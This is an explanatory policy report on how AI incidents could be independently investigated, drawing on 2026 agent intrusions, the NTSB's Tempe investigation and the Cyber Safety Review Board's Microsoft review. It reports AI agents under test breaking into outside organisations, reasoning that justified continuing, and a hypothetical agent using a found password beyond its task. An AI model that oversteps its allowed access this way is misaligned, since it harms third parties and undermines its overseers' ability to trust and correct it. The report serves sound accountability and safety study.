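# Independent investigation of AI incidents: access to logs and model weights, and whether findings of cause can be trusted

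## What does attributing an AI incident mean, and who does it today?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or could easily have done so. Attribution is a reasoned finding about who or what caused it. The cause may be a person who directed the system, a fault in software or its configuration, a misaligned action, or a mixture of these. A misaligned action is one that the model took against the intentions of its developer or user, with no human directing it. Attribution became a practical question in 2026, when several AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

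A company that discovers an intruder on its servers may be able to tell from the speed and volume of the activity that the intruder is an AI agent, a model set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. The company still knows very little about the cause. In September 2025, hackers used Anthropic's coding assistant to attack about 30 organisations, and CircleID reported that roughly 80–90% of the execution ran without direct human control. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone directing them. Anthropic's models got into three organisations because a test that should have been sealed off had a live internet connection. A victim could see much the same activity in each case. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your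 Own AI Model* argues that the operator's speed and autonomy are new, whether the operator is a human or a model, but the techniques are not.

### What an agent leaves behind

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, learned in training. Inference means running the model on an input to get an output. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model again and inspect its internal workings. Everyone else sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back. The provider normally keeps an inference log of these exchanges, which records the time, the account and the model version.

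A model on its own only produces output. The software around it turns that output into action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this software scaffolding, and engineers also call it a harness. The scaffolding combines standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any incoming documents into an input, which it passes to the model. If the reply requests a tool, the scaffolding runs the tool and includes the result in the next input. A long task may repeat this loop thousands of times.

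A transcript is the record of one run. It should include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. An agent audit trail links the records of every system the agent accessed, so an investigator can follow an action from the instruction to the server it reached.

Actual records tend to be less complete than this. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own machines, by comparing copies of the disk taken before and after each action. Session transcripts were the richest source of evidence. But the program did not keep the exact input that the model received at each step, and the files that fed into that input may have changed before an investigator sees them. Model providers have also moved towards encrypting the raw reasoning and showing customers a summary.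 A customer's transcript can therefore look complete but lack the part that matters most for explaining what happened.

### Four questions under one name

"Attribution" covers at least four questions, and they need different evidence.

1. Which machine or account acted? Network records, login records and the provider's account data bear on this.
2. Which model and version was running? The inference log should show it, provided that the version label is accurate and the provider has kept that version.
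3. What instructions did it have? These include the system prompt and the user's request, and also any text the agent met on the way, since a web page or an email can carry hidden commands (a prompt injection).
4. Why did it act as it did? The transcript helps, and so do experiments on the model, such as rerunning it from the same point with one piece of evidence changed.

In some of the technical literature, attribution means only the first. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, define agent attribution as linking an observed interaction to the account behind the model calls. In their simplest method, an authorised investigator plants a distinctive string where the agent will read it, then asks the provider to search a narrow window of its logs for that string. This can find an account, but the account must still be linked to a person. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed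 design for recording what agents do, notes that no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authority back to the human who gave it.

The fourth question can remain unanswered after the others have been answered. In a hypothetical case, a freight broker uses an agent to reconcile invoices. One night the agent finds a supplier's password in an old email thread, logs in to the supplier's system and copies the full price list. By the next afternoon the broker knows that the account was its own, which model version was running, and that the instruction was to clear all disputed invoices before the end of the month. Nobody had asked for a price list, and the broker finds no hidden command in the emails. The agent's chain of thought contains the line "the supplier has shared this login with us".

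The model may have misread the thread, which would be a mistake. Or the thread may have made it clear enough that the login was private, and the model wrote down the interpretation that let it continue, which would be a misaligned action. Or the scaffolding may have cut off the end of a long email, where the supplier asked the broker to delete the password, and nobody stored the input as the model received it. That would be a software fault. The broker runs the agent ten more times on the same files. The agent logs in four times and asks a human six times, which does little to show which explanation is right.

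Gruber and Hilgert demonstrated that last difficulty by giving OpenClaw identical requests under fixed conditions and getting different traces. Asked for a reminder, the agent might create a scheduled job or edit a different file altogether. They conclude that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a single explanation, and they treat attribution as interpretation. Their scale runs from actions the user directly instructed, through actions the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, to actions it initiated itself. It also allows "indeterminate", which an honest investigator will probably need quite often.

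Anthropic faced a real version of the broker's problem. It knew the accounts, models and prompts involved, and it had transcripts that included the models' reasoning. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) judged the break-ins "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, and the models' reasoning repeatedly described the systems they reached as part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its answer, although the answers to the first three questions were still the same. After rerunning the models from points in the transcripts and examining their internal activity, it found reckless behaviour and a bias towards interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. It conceded that it should not have made such strong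 claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

### Three levels of access

What an investigator can conclude depends heavily on what the investigator can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access covers inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside.
- Grey-box access adds logs, prompts, records of tool use and the surrounding software.
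- White-box access adds the weights and the training data.

They present these as idealised positions. In practice an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or logs without the system prompt.

They also work through a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's agent starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document in the agent's reference store, a prompt injection, a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool. A regulator with black-box access can show that the bad advice is systematic, but cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in its inputs, and by then the provider has updated the model. The firm, which has grey-box access, shows that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the recorded policy checks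 ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. Only the provider can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence.

The case is simpler than a real incident because its inventors chose the cause. They also warn that white-box methods are often approximate and give indications rather than proof. Anthropic had white-box access to its own models and searched their training for the origin of the biased reasoning, but found no definitive root cause. So white-box access greatly improves the chances of answering the "why" question, but it may not be enough.

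### Who holds the evidence

| Party | Usually holds | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that serves its own model | Weights, training data, inference logs, account details | Records of what a customer's agent did on outside systems |
| Cloud host | Machine, storage and network records; also inference logs if it serves the model | Training data, the purpose of the run |
| Business customer | System prompt, scaffolding, tool records, local transcripts | Weights, often the raw chain of thought |
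| Victim | Its own server logs, the accounts and traffic involved | The model's identity, instructions and reasoning |

The split matters because neither side can make the connection alone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker events, which was enough to reconstruct the timeline, but the company did not know which model had powered the attack. The two companies made the link only after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and they compared their findings. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigative methods can close such gaps in individual cases, but they worry about the number of cases.

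Two situations change who holds the records in the table. When an operator runs a downloadable model on its own machines, no outside provider has an inference log, so the operator, a possible suspect, holds the fullest record. When a developer tests its own model, it is also the customer, so it holds nearly everything except the victim's records and also has the most to lose.

### Who investigates, and what each would like to find

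Today the developer usually does most of the work of attributing an incident. OpenAI ran its own inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion with outside lawyers and CrowdStrike, a security firm retained to assist them. The developer's staff may also investigate customers' misuse of a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a threat intelligence team that disrupts such operations and passes intelligence to authorities where appropriate.

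A developer can benefit from almost any explanation of an incident. Calling it a bug implies that it can be fixed and leaves the model's reputation mostly intact. Calling it misuse shifts the blame to a customer or a criminal. Calling the model rogue sounds worst, but it can suggest that nobody could have foreseen the incident, and it advertises how capable the model is. Truesec, a security firm, distrusts the rogue-agent account of the Hugging Face intrusion. On its reading of the official timeline, OpenAI let an agent work on a hacking problem for days without human supervision, which points to inadequate controls.

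Money is also at stake. OpenAI was heading for a stock market listing when Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation in August, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported a suit over the agents' attacks the following month.

Developers' findings may still be correct. Anthropic's September answer was less flattering than its July one, and the company published a transcript so that others could build on its analysis. In the same post, however, it cites the incidents as one reason to support coordinated pacing of AI development, so even an unflattering finding can serve a company's policy. Ezell and colleagues also observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find, and outsiders cannot see what they leave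 out.

The other investigators have interests too. A victim's security team wants to fix the vulnerability and reassure customers, and it is easier to explain an unprecedented autonomous attacker to customers than an ordinary weakness, although Hugging Face did disclose its own weakness. Police and prosecutors look for a person and an intention. Government testers may not be neutral either, because they run agents themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and traced them to agents that the institute was testing.

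Outside evaluators investigate by invitation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. It was not paid, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from its account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that METR's work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, says that such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

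### Cause, blame and liability

A finding of cause explains how an event came about, and it can name several causes. Ezell and colleagues describe a chain that runs from a system's training and design, through its tools and inputs at the time, to visible errors in how the agent handled information. On this view, the question of whether an incident was a bug or misalignment often presents a false choice. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, the failure to isolate the test environments and the models' behavior can both be causes. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, and also that its models behaved badly once they were outside.

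Blame is a judgement about who should have acted differently. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a security executive at the software company Ivanti, offers the analogy that a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even if the owner intended none of it. Engineers often deliberately leave blame out of a review, which they call a blameless postmortem, because people talk more freely when nobody is assigning fault. Anthropic's July review followed that practice.

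Legal liability for the event is unsettled. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, thinks the acts OpenAI described would likely fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, if a human had performed them. However, no individual operator directed them. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether the company could be exposed under the same statute when the actor is an autonomous agent. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing law may not provide a clear answer. Some of the legal experts in Tucker's account expect criminal cases to face an extremely high burden because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to break into other networks.

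A court could decide who is liable for an AI incident from what the company knew and which safeguards it had, without learning why the model acted. A full explanation of the model's actions may also leave nobody liable. The US National Transportation Safety Board, the usual template for an independent AI investigator, keeps its findings of cause separate from liability. This separation is useful for AI because the remedy depends on the cause. If an open internet connection was the whole cause, closing it fixes the problem. If the model also tends to continue despite signs that its target is real, everyone who gives it a browser needs to know, regardless of who is liable.

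## How does the NTSB establish causes, and where does its method stop?

The NTSB has investigated transport accidents in the United States since 1967. It is independent of the regulators and writes no safety rules. It issues a finding of "probable cause" and makes recommendations to whoever could prevent a repeat. Its investigation of a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is the best case for judging how its method would apply to AI, because the car that hit her was driving itself.

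### The Tempe investigation, step by step

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and one employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

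The board was notified the next day. It sent investigators to cover the road, the vehicle, the company's operations, human performance and the onboard recorders. It did not have to take the case, because 49 U.S.C. §1131, which sets out its general authority, lets it select which highway accidents to investigate. Under §1132, it must investigate every accident involving a civil aircraft. After a major air crash it sends a "go team". *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* (Clark, 2025) describes a team that can reach the scene on 24 hours' notice, with an investigator-in-charge and specialists in structures, aircraft systems, engines, human performance and survival.

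In aviation, the duty to preserve evidence begins before any investigator arrives. Under 49 CFR §830.10, an NTSB regulation, the aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, the records and the recorders' contents until the board takes custody. Nobody may move wreckage except to free people, protect the public or prevent further damage. Once the board has custody, only people authorised by the investigator-in-charge may have access (§831.12).

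Custody of the evidence was looser in Tempe. Four days after the crash, with the board's investigators present, the police drove the same SUV towards the site at 5 mph to test how far away a driver could see an officer standing in for the pedestrian. They found that the officer was visible from 637 feet.

Investigators also need people who understand the machine, and most of those people work for the companies involved. The board therefore invites companies and agencies to join the investigation as "parties" and supply experts. In Tempe, the parties were Uber's group, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which sets out the facts about the driving system, lists a three-person working group: a board investigator as chairman, the chief of staff of Uber's group and a senior technical adviser from Volvo.

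Part 831 of the regulations sets the terms of this arrangement. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, has a right to be a party. Company representatives must sign an agreement, follow the board's instructions and get approval before releasing information. Lawyers and people who represent insurers or claimants cannot serve as representatives. A company that reviews its own procedures after the accident must give the board the findings, and one that withholds information can lose its party status. Parties may propose a probable cause in writing, but only the board determines the cause.

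The board publishes the factual reports in a docket, separately from its analysis, so that outsiders who doubt the conclusion can check the facts behind it. The Tempe docket, HWY18MH010, has 44 items. Three board members adopted the final report on 19 November 2019, 20 months after the crash. One of them, Bruce Landsberg, added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable".

Twenty months is not unusual for the board. Since 2024, §1131(f) has required it to explain the delay to Congress when a report takes more than two years. An AI developer could easily have replaced the model several times by then.

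The NTSB made six recommendations in the report. In two of them, it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated vehicles and to evaluate those assessments. The others went to Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle officials and Uber's group. The NTSB (2019) requested a response by letter within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied after 86 days.

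### What the logs showed, and what the board concluded

Uber gave the investigators a dataset that covered the preparations for the trip and about 39 minutes on public roads. It included the driving system's logs, video from inside and outside the car, and data from the tablet that the operator used to flag problems. At the investigators' request, Uber also supplied a playback of the sensor data. From this the NTSB built a timeline:

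| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's way |
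| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that the object was moving steadily across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, preventing the crash would have required harder braking than the system's limits allowed. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the system to wait one second before braking. After that second, the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The system instead sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

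These were Uber's own records, so the investigators compared them with data from Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which had stored between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact. The overlapping figures for the car's movement matched. The investigators had nothing to compare with Uber's log of how its software had classified the pedestrian, because Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was switched off during the trip and had recorded nothing.

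Outside records did more to establish what the operator was doing. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she was attending to the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction at that time. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The cabin video showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

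Company documents showed that Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn. They also showed that it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, but checked the cabin videos infrequently. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

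The board left the software's errors out of the probable cause and listed them among its findings, as a known limitation whose risk Uber had failed to manage. I think that was reasonable for a test vehicle, which everyone expected to make mistakes, but it meant the board did not have to explain why the system mistook a person for a vehicle.

 

*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) counted 30 pieces of evidence in the docket that related to the AI system. Most were policies, procedures and other documentation, and a few were sensor data and model outputs. None came from the stage at which Uber developed and trained its models. The paper recommends that AI investigations generally start with such conventional documents, because no reliable method yet exists for analysing the model itself. Tempe is therefore a good precedent for getting a company's logs and internal records, but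 it offers little guidance on examining weights. The crucial behaviour in Tempe also followed from rules that engineers had written down, such as the one-second delay, whereas no comparable written rule explains why a language model uses a password it has found.

### The powers behind the cooperation

Uber's cooperation took place under a statute that gave the board ways to insist. The main provisions are these:

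| Power or protection | Where it is |
|---|---|
| Enter the accident site and do anything necessary to investigate | 49 U.S.C. §1134(a)(1) |
| Inspect any related record, including electronic records | §1134(a)(2) |
| Decide how testing is done, by whom and who watches | §1134(d); 49 CFR §831.9(c) |
| Demand evidence and testimony by subpoena, enforceable in federal court | 49 CFR §831.9 |
| Require recorders, the information needed to read them, and design data | 49 U.S.C. §1134(g) |
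| Take priority over other federal investigations, except in suspected crimes | §1131(a)(2) |
| Keep the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages | §1154(b) |

The board's exclusive control over testing matters because a test can destroy or alter evidence, and whoever designs it can influence the result. In the Tempe investigation, Volvo and Uber ran the simulations. Volvo found that its own automatic braking, which Uber had switched off, would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber found that its newer software would have braked in time. Both results may well be right, but each suited the company that produced it. In 2024 Congress added subsection (g) to §1134 of the U.S. Code (*Inspections and autopsies*) so that the board can require the data for its own physics-based simulations. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be to rerun the model, which requires access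 to the weights or to a preserved copy that the developer runs under supervision.

The 2022 edition of the regulations caps the NTSB's fines at only $1,850 for breaches of certain provisions, including the duty to preserve aircraft wreckage. A court order to obey a subpoena is a much more serious threat, and one the Cyber Safety Review Board never had. The NTSB can also publish confidential commercial information when it needs to support a key finding, after giving the company at least 10 days' notice. In METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, OpenAI could redact non-public information.

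In return, companies get some protection. Under §1154(b) of the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of a board report in a civil action for damages related to a matter in the report. A company's engineer can therefore help establish that a part failed without the board's finding being used against the company in such a suit. However, Clark explains that courts have applied this protection to the board's own determinations and not to the factual reports of individual investigators. Families' lawyers cannot join the investigation, but they can eventually obtain the facts and argue in court for a different cause.

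### Why recorders matter as much as powers

A subpoena can only obtain records that exist. US aviation rules require airliners to carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, which must survive a crash and keep specified information, so airlines cannot choose to leave that information unrecorded. After a crash, investigators can take the recorders and read the data themselves.

Mandatory recording also intrudes on privacy, which the law addresses separately. The board generally may not publish cockpit recordings, and §1154(a) of the U.S. Code (*Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts*) limits what litigants can obtain. Pilots can accept a cockpit microphone more easily if their last conversation won't be broadcast. An AI investigator would face a similar problem with logs that contain customers' conversations.

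No comparable rule governed the driving system in Tempe. The detailed logs existed because Uber wanted data to improve a product it was developing. Uber chose what to record and in what format, and the NTSB relied on Uber for both the playback and a summary of the data. Subsection (g) now reduces this dependence by letting the board demand the information needed to interpret a recording. The board still cannot recover data the company never stored. Most records of AI agents today are closer to Uber's logs than to a flight recorder's data.

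### When a party withholds, rejects or ignores

The party system works best when the companies know what is relevant and hand it over. TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing 230 people. The board concluded in 2000 that vapour in the centre fuel tank had exploded, most likely because a short circuit outside the tank had sent excessive voltage into it. Boeing was a party to the investigation. In 1980 it had studied overheating around the fuel tanks of a military version of the 747, but the board did not receive that study until 1999. The investigators worked without it for about three years, either because someone hid it or because the military side of the company never passed it on.

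The board had subpoena power throughout, but that power is of limited use when no investigator knows to request a document. If the board had expelled Boeing, it would have lost access to the people who knew the aircraft best. AI developers would also know more than investigators, probably by a wider margin, since few outsiders know which internal evaluations a developer has run or what its staff have noticed about a model.

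The board can also fail to persuade others when it has excellent records. EgyptAir Flight 990 dived into the Atlantic in October 1999, killing 217 people. Egypt delegated the investigation to the United States, and both flight recorders were recovered. In 2002 the board attributed the crash to the relief first officer's flight control inputs, but said it had not determined why he made them. Egypt rejected the finding and argued that the system controlling the aircraft's pitch had failed mechanically.

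The two sides disagreed partly over the evidence, but each also had something to protect, since the pilot and airline were Egyptian and the aircraft was American. The board determined what the pilot did, but not why. The equivalent for an AI incident would be to show which commands the model issued without settling whether it had misunderstood its situation or knowingly gone against its instructions. AI investigators have an advantage because they can rerun a model many times, but a developer or foreign government that dislikes their conclusion could still dispute what the reruns mean.

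The board also cannot enforce its recommendations. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to keep them apart from planes, and for failing to act on earlier warnings. By September 2026, the board had rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations (Shepardson 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*).

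One dispute concerned ADS-B In, a system that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said it could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA had not agreed to require it, and its head had said he would prefer direction from Congress. The board applies its label "Unacceptable" to slow action and inadequate alternatives as well as refusals. Under §1135 the Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation within 90 days and may refuse it, but must give reasons for doing so.

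So the board's influence depends on a regulator or legislature that is willing to act. Aviation has a regulator that can ground a plane, but an AI board's recommendations could go to companies that no agency has the power to overrule.

### Accident or crime?

The NTSB normally has priority over other federal investigators. Under 49 U.S.C. §1131(a)(2)(B), it must give up that priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, notifies it that circumstances "reasonably indicate" an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The board may still continue its own investigation. Even without that notice, if a federal law enforcement agency tells the board that it suspects such an act, the board must make sure that evidence of the crime is preserved.

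Congress added both clauses in 2000, after TWA 800 showed how awkward the overlap could be. Many people at first suspected a bomb or a missile, and the FBI ran a criminal investigation alongside the board's for more than a year but found no evidence of a crime. Clark says the FBI took over priority in that case, but the formal handover rule did not yet exist. Within weeks of the EgyptAir 990 crash, the board considered passing that case to the FBI, but Egypt objected and the board kept it.

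The order matters because a safety board wants to quickly warn everyone who operates the same equipment, while the FBI is looking for a person to charge. The FBI may keep evidence secret for years because it has to protect a possible prosecution, and witnesses who fear charges have good reason to say nothing.

For AI incidents, the rule could give the FBI priority in most intrusions from the start. The NTSB's test is whether a crime may have caused the event, and with an AI agent the answer can depend on who or what was responsible, which the investigation has yet to establish. When Hugging Face found an attacker on its servers, the intrusion was something that would ordinarily be a crime. It emerged only later that OpenAI's agents had acted without a human directing them. An Attorney General applying the test on the first day could reasonably have given the FBI priority.

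A board for AI incidents would therefore need a way to work alongside criminal investigators before anyone knows whether a crime was committed. The NTSB's duty to preserve evidence when a crime is suspected is probably the easiest part to adopt. Both sets of investigators need the same logs and the same version of the model, and the developer may delete or replace either while the investigators decide who goes first.

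## What did the Cyber Safety Review Board achieve without legal powers?

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) was a US attempt to build something like the NTSB for computer security. It reviewed major cyber incidents from 2022 until January 2025, and could ask companies for evidence but not compel them to provide it. Its investigation of a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service is the nearest precedent for getting a large technology company to explain a failure in its own systems.

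### A board without a statute

President Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021, in Executive Order 14028, after hackers got into government networks through SolarWinds software. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in February 2022. Congress never wrote it into law. Under DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022), the homeland security secretary could decide every two years whether to renew the board. MeriTalk reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, managed and funded it. CISA's director also appointed the standing members, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024).

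By January 2024 the board had 15 members, all with other jobs. They included officials from the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and other agencies, and seven people from firms such as Google, Palo Alto Networks and Verizon, according to *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), written testimony to the Senate by Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Unlike the NTSB, the board had no subpoena power. It also couldn't choose its own cases. Only the president, the secretary or CISA's director could assign it an incident, as Hanson (2026) explains in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*.

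### Log4j and Lapsus$

The board's first report, in 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, a free software component that a huge number of programs use. The flaw gave attackers a way into those programs. The report made 19 recommendations and praised CISA for leading the response, according to Federal News Network. CISA funded the board and had a seat on it, though it may well have deserved the praise. Herr says commentators widely praised the report, although some found its advice too broad.

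The second report, in 2023, covered Lapsus$, a criminal group that broke into large companies with familiar tricks, such as deceiving staff into giving it access. The choice of subject was less well received because industry and other government bodies were already studying the group. But this report led to the board's clearest policy result. It recommended action against SIM swapping, in which a fraudster gets a phone company to move a victim's number to the fraudster's phone. The Federal Communications Commission then adopted rules against the practice, and the commission's chair publicly credited the board. Herr finds the effect of the Log4j report harder to isolate, since the flaw had alarmed people enough to act.

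### What Microsoft was asked, and what it gave

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that the group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. Microsoft's systems accept a login token if it carries a valid signature, so anyone with the key can forge tokens and enter accounts without a password. This key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. It should only have worked for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open government and business mailboxes too.

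On 11 August 2023 the homeland security secretary asked the board to assess the intrusion and, more broadly, how cloud companies verify who is logging in. The board requested briefings and documents, and 20 organisations took part. Microsoft gave extensive briefings and written answers, and the board thanked the company for its "full cooperation".

Google, Amazon and Oracle told the board how they protected their own login systems. They had a commercial interest in the comparison, but their information let the board show that other companies already used controls that Microsoft lacked.

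The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had replaced its consumer signing keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. It also failed to detect that hackers controlled the laptop of an engineer from a company it had bought, and let the laptop connect to its network. The board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan with deadlines for fixing these problems.

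The board also got Microsoft to correct a public statement. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote in a blog post that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of any dump containing the key, and told the board so in November. But it left the post unchanged, telling the board that the errors were "not material". When the board asked about its plans to correct the post, Microsoft replied that describing them would reveal privileged legal advice. The board kept asking, and Microsoft corrected the post on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the board's report.

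### The missing logs

Missing logs hampered the investigation. Microsoft lacked the logs that might have shown how the key was stolen, and most victims lacked logs of who had opened their mail.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Nine months later it still did not know how or when the hackers got the key. Its leading theory was that the key had left the secure system through an operational error and that the hackers had reached the key through the engineer's account in 2021. Microsoft had no log of this and no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions.

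Missing logs therefore did leave the theft unexplained, as the usual account says. But the board could not show that better logs would have explained it, because nobody knows how the key was stolen. The board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires.

The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to mailboxes. In mid-June, a rule its security staff had written to spot unusual access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft, which had not noticed the intrusion. Ten days later Microsoft discovered the forged tokens.

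The licence alone would not have been enough. The board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail, and State's rules drew on three years of experience. Other parties had much less to work with:

| Party | Records | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Premium mailbox log, with its own alerts | Detected the intrusion |
| Commerce Department | No premium log until Microsoft switched it on after the intrusion | Could not fully assess what the hackers had done |
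| UK victims | No premium log | Britain's cybersecurity agency struggled to verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity |
| Microsoft | Internal logs, including uses of the stolen key | Identified the victims, but not how the key was stolen |

CISA tried to reproduce the attack. It could not forge a token without the stolen key, so it generated its own tokens and tested the later steps. The tests showed that the hackers could not have taken the emails without leaving entries in the log the State Department had bought. Investigators without an AI model's weights would face a similar limit on what they could reproduce.

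### The critics and their remedies

The main public criticism of the board came at a Senate hearing in January 2024, two months before it finished its Microsoft report (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Tarah Wheeler, one of three witnesses and the head of a security company, said that an NTSB organised like the board would leave crash investigations to the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive. She thought the board's first two reports had told people what they already knew, which was to install updates and use stronger login checks. She wanted full-time investigators who would trace where each process had failed.

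John Miller, who represented a trade group of 80 large technology companies including Microsoft, asked for published criteria for choosing cases and a clear process for members with conflicts of interest to step aside. Herr agreed about the criteria but thought conflicts were partly unavoidable, because people with no ties to these systems would know too little about them. Herr suggested a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who stepped aside.

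Some members stepped aside from the Microsoft review, the first time any had done so. Of the 12 who took part, four came from outside government, and none of those four worked for Google, Amazon or Oracle. That kept Microsoft's competitors out of the review, but CISA, the FBI and the NSA each had a member on the board and also gave evidence to it.

Herr thought the board's biggest shortcoming was that it never reviewed SolarWinds, although the executive order had explicitly asked it to. He speculated that a review might have embarrassed the government, or that the board might have been unable to get useful evidence without subpoenas.

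DHS had already proposed a remedy in *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which would have given the board a statute, permanent staff and the power to demand that records be preserved. Outside members would have been barred from matters in which their employers had a financial interest. The board could have issued a subpoena after a two-thirds vote that excluded outside members, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce it. Companies would have had a reason to cooperate early, because those that supplied information voluntarily would have received protections from lawsuits and regulators that subpoenaed companies would not.

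The draft would have solved only part of the SolarWinds problem, because its subpoena power did not cover government agencies. It also let the secretary appoint every member and set no limits on removing them. The Atlantic Council (2024) argued that a statute should help the board withstand political pressure, but the draft would have given it little protection.

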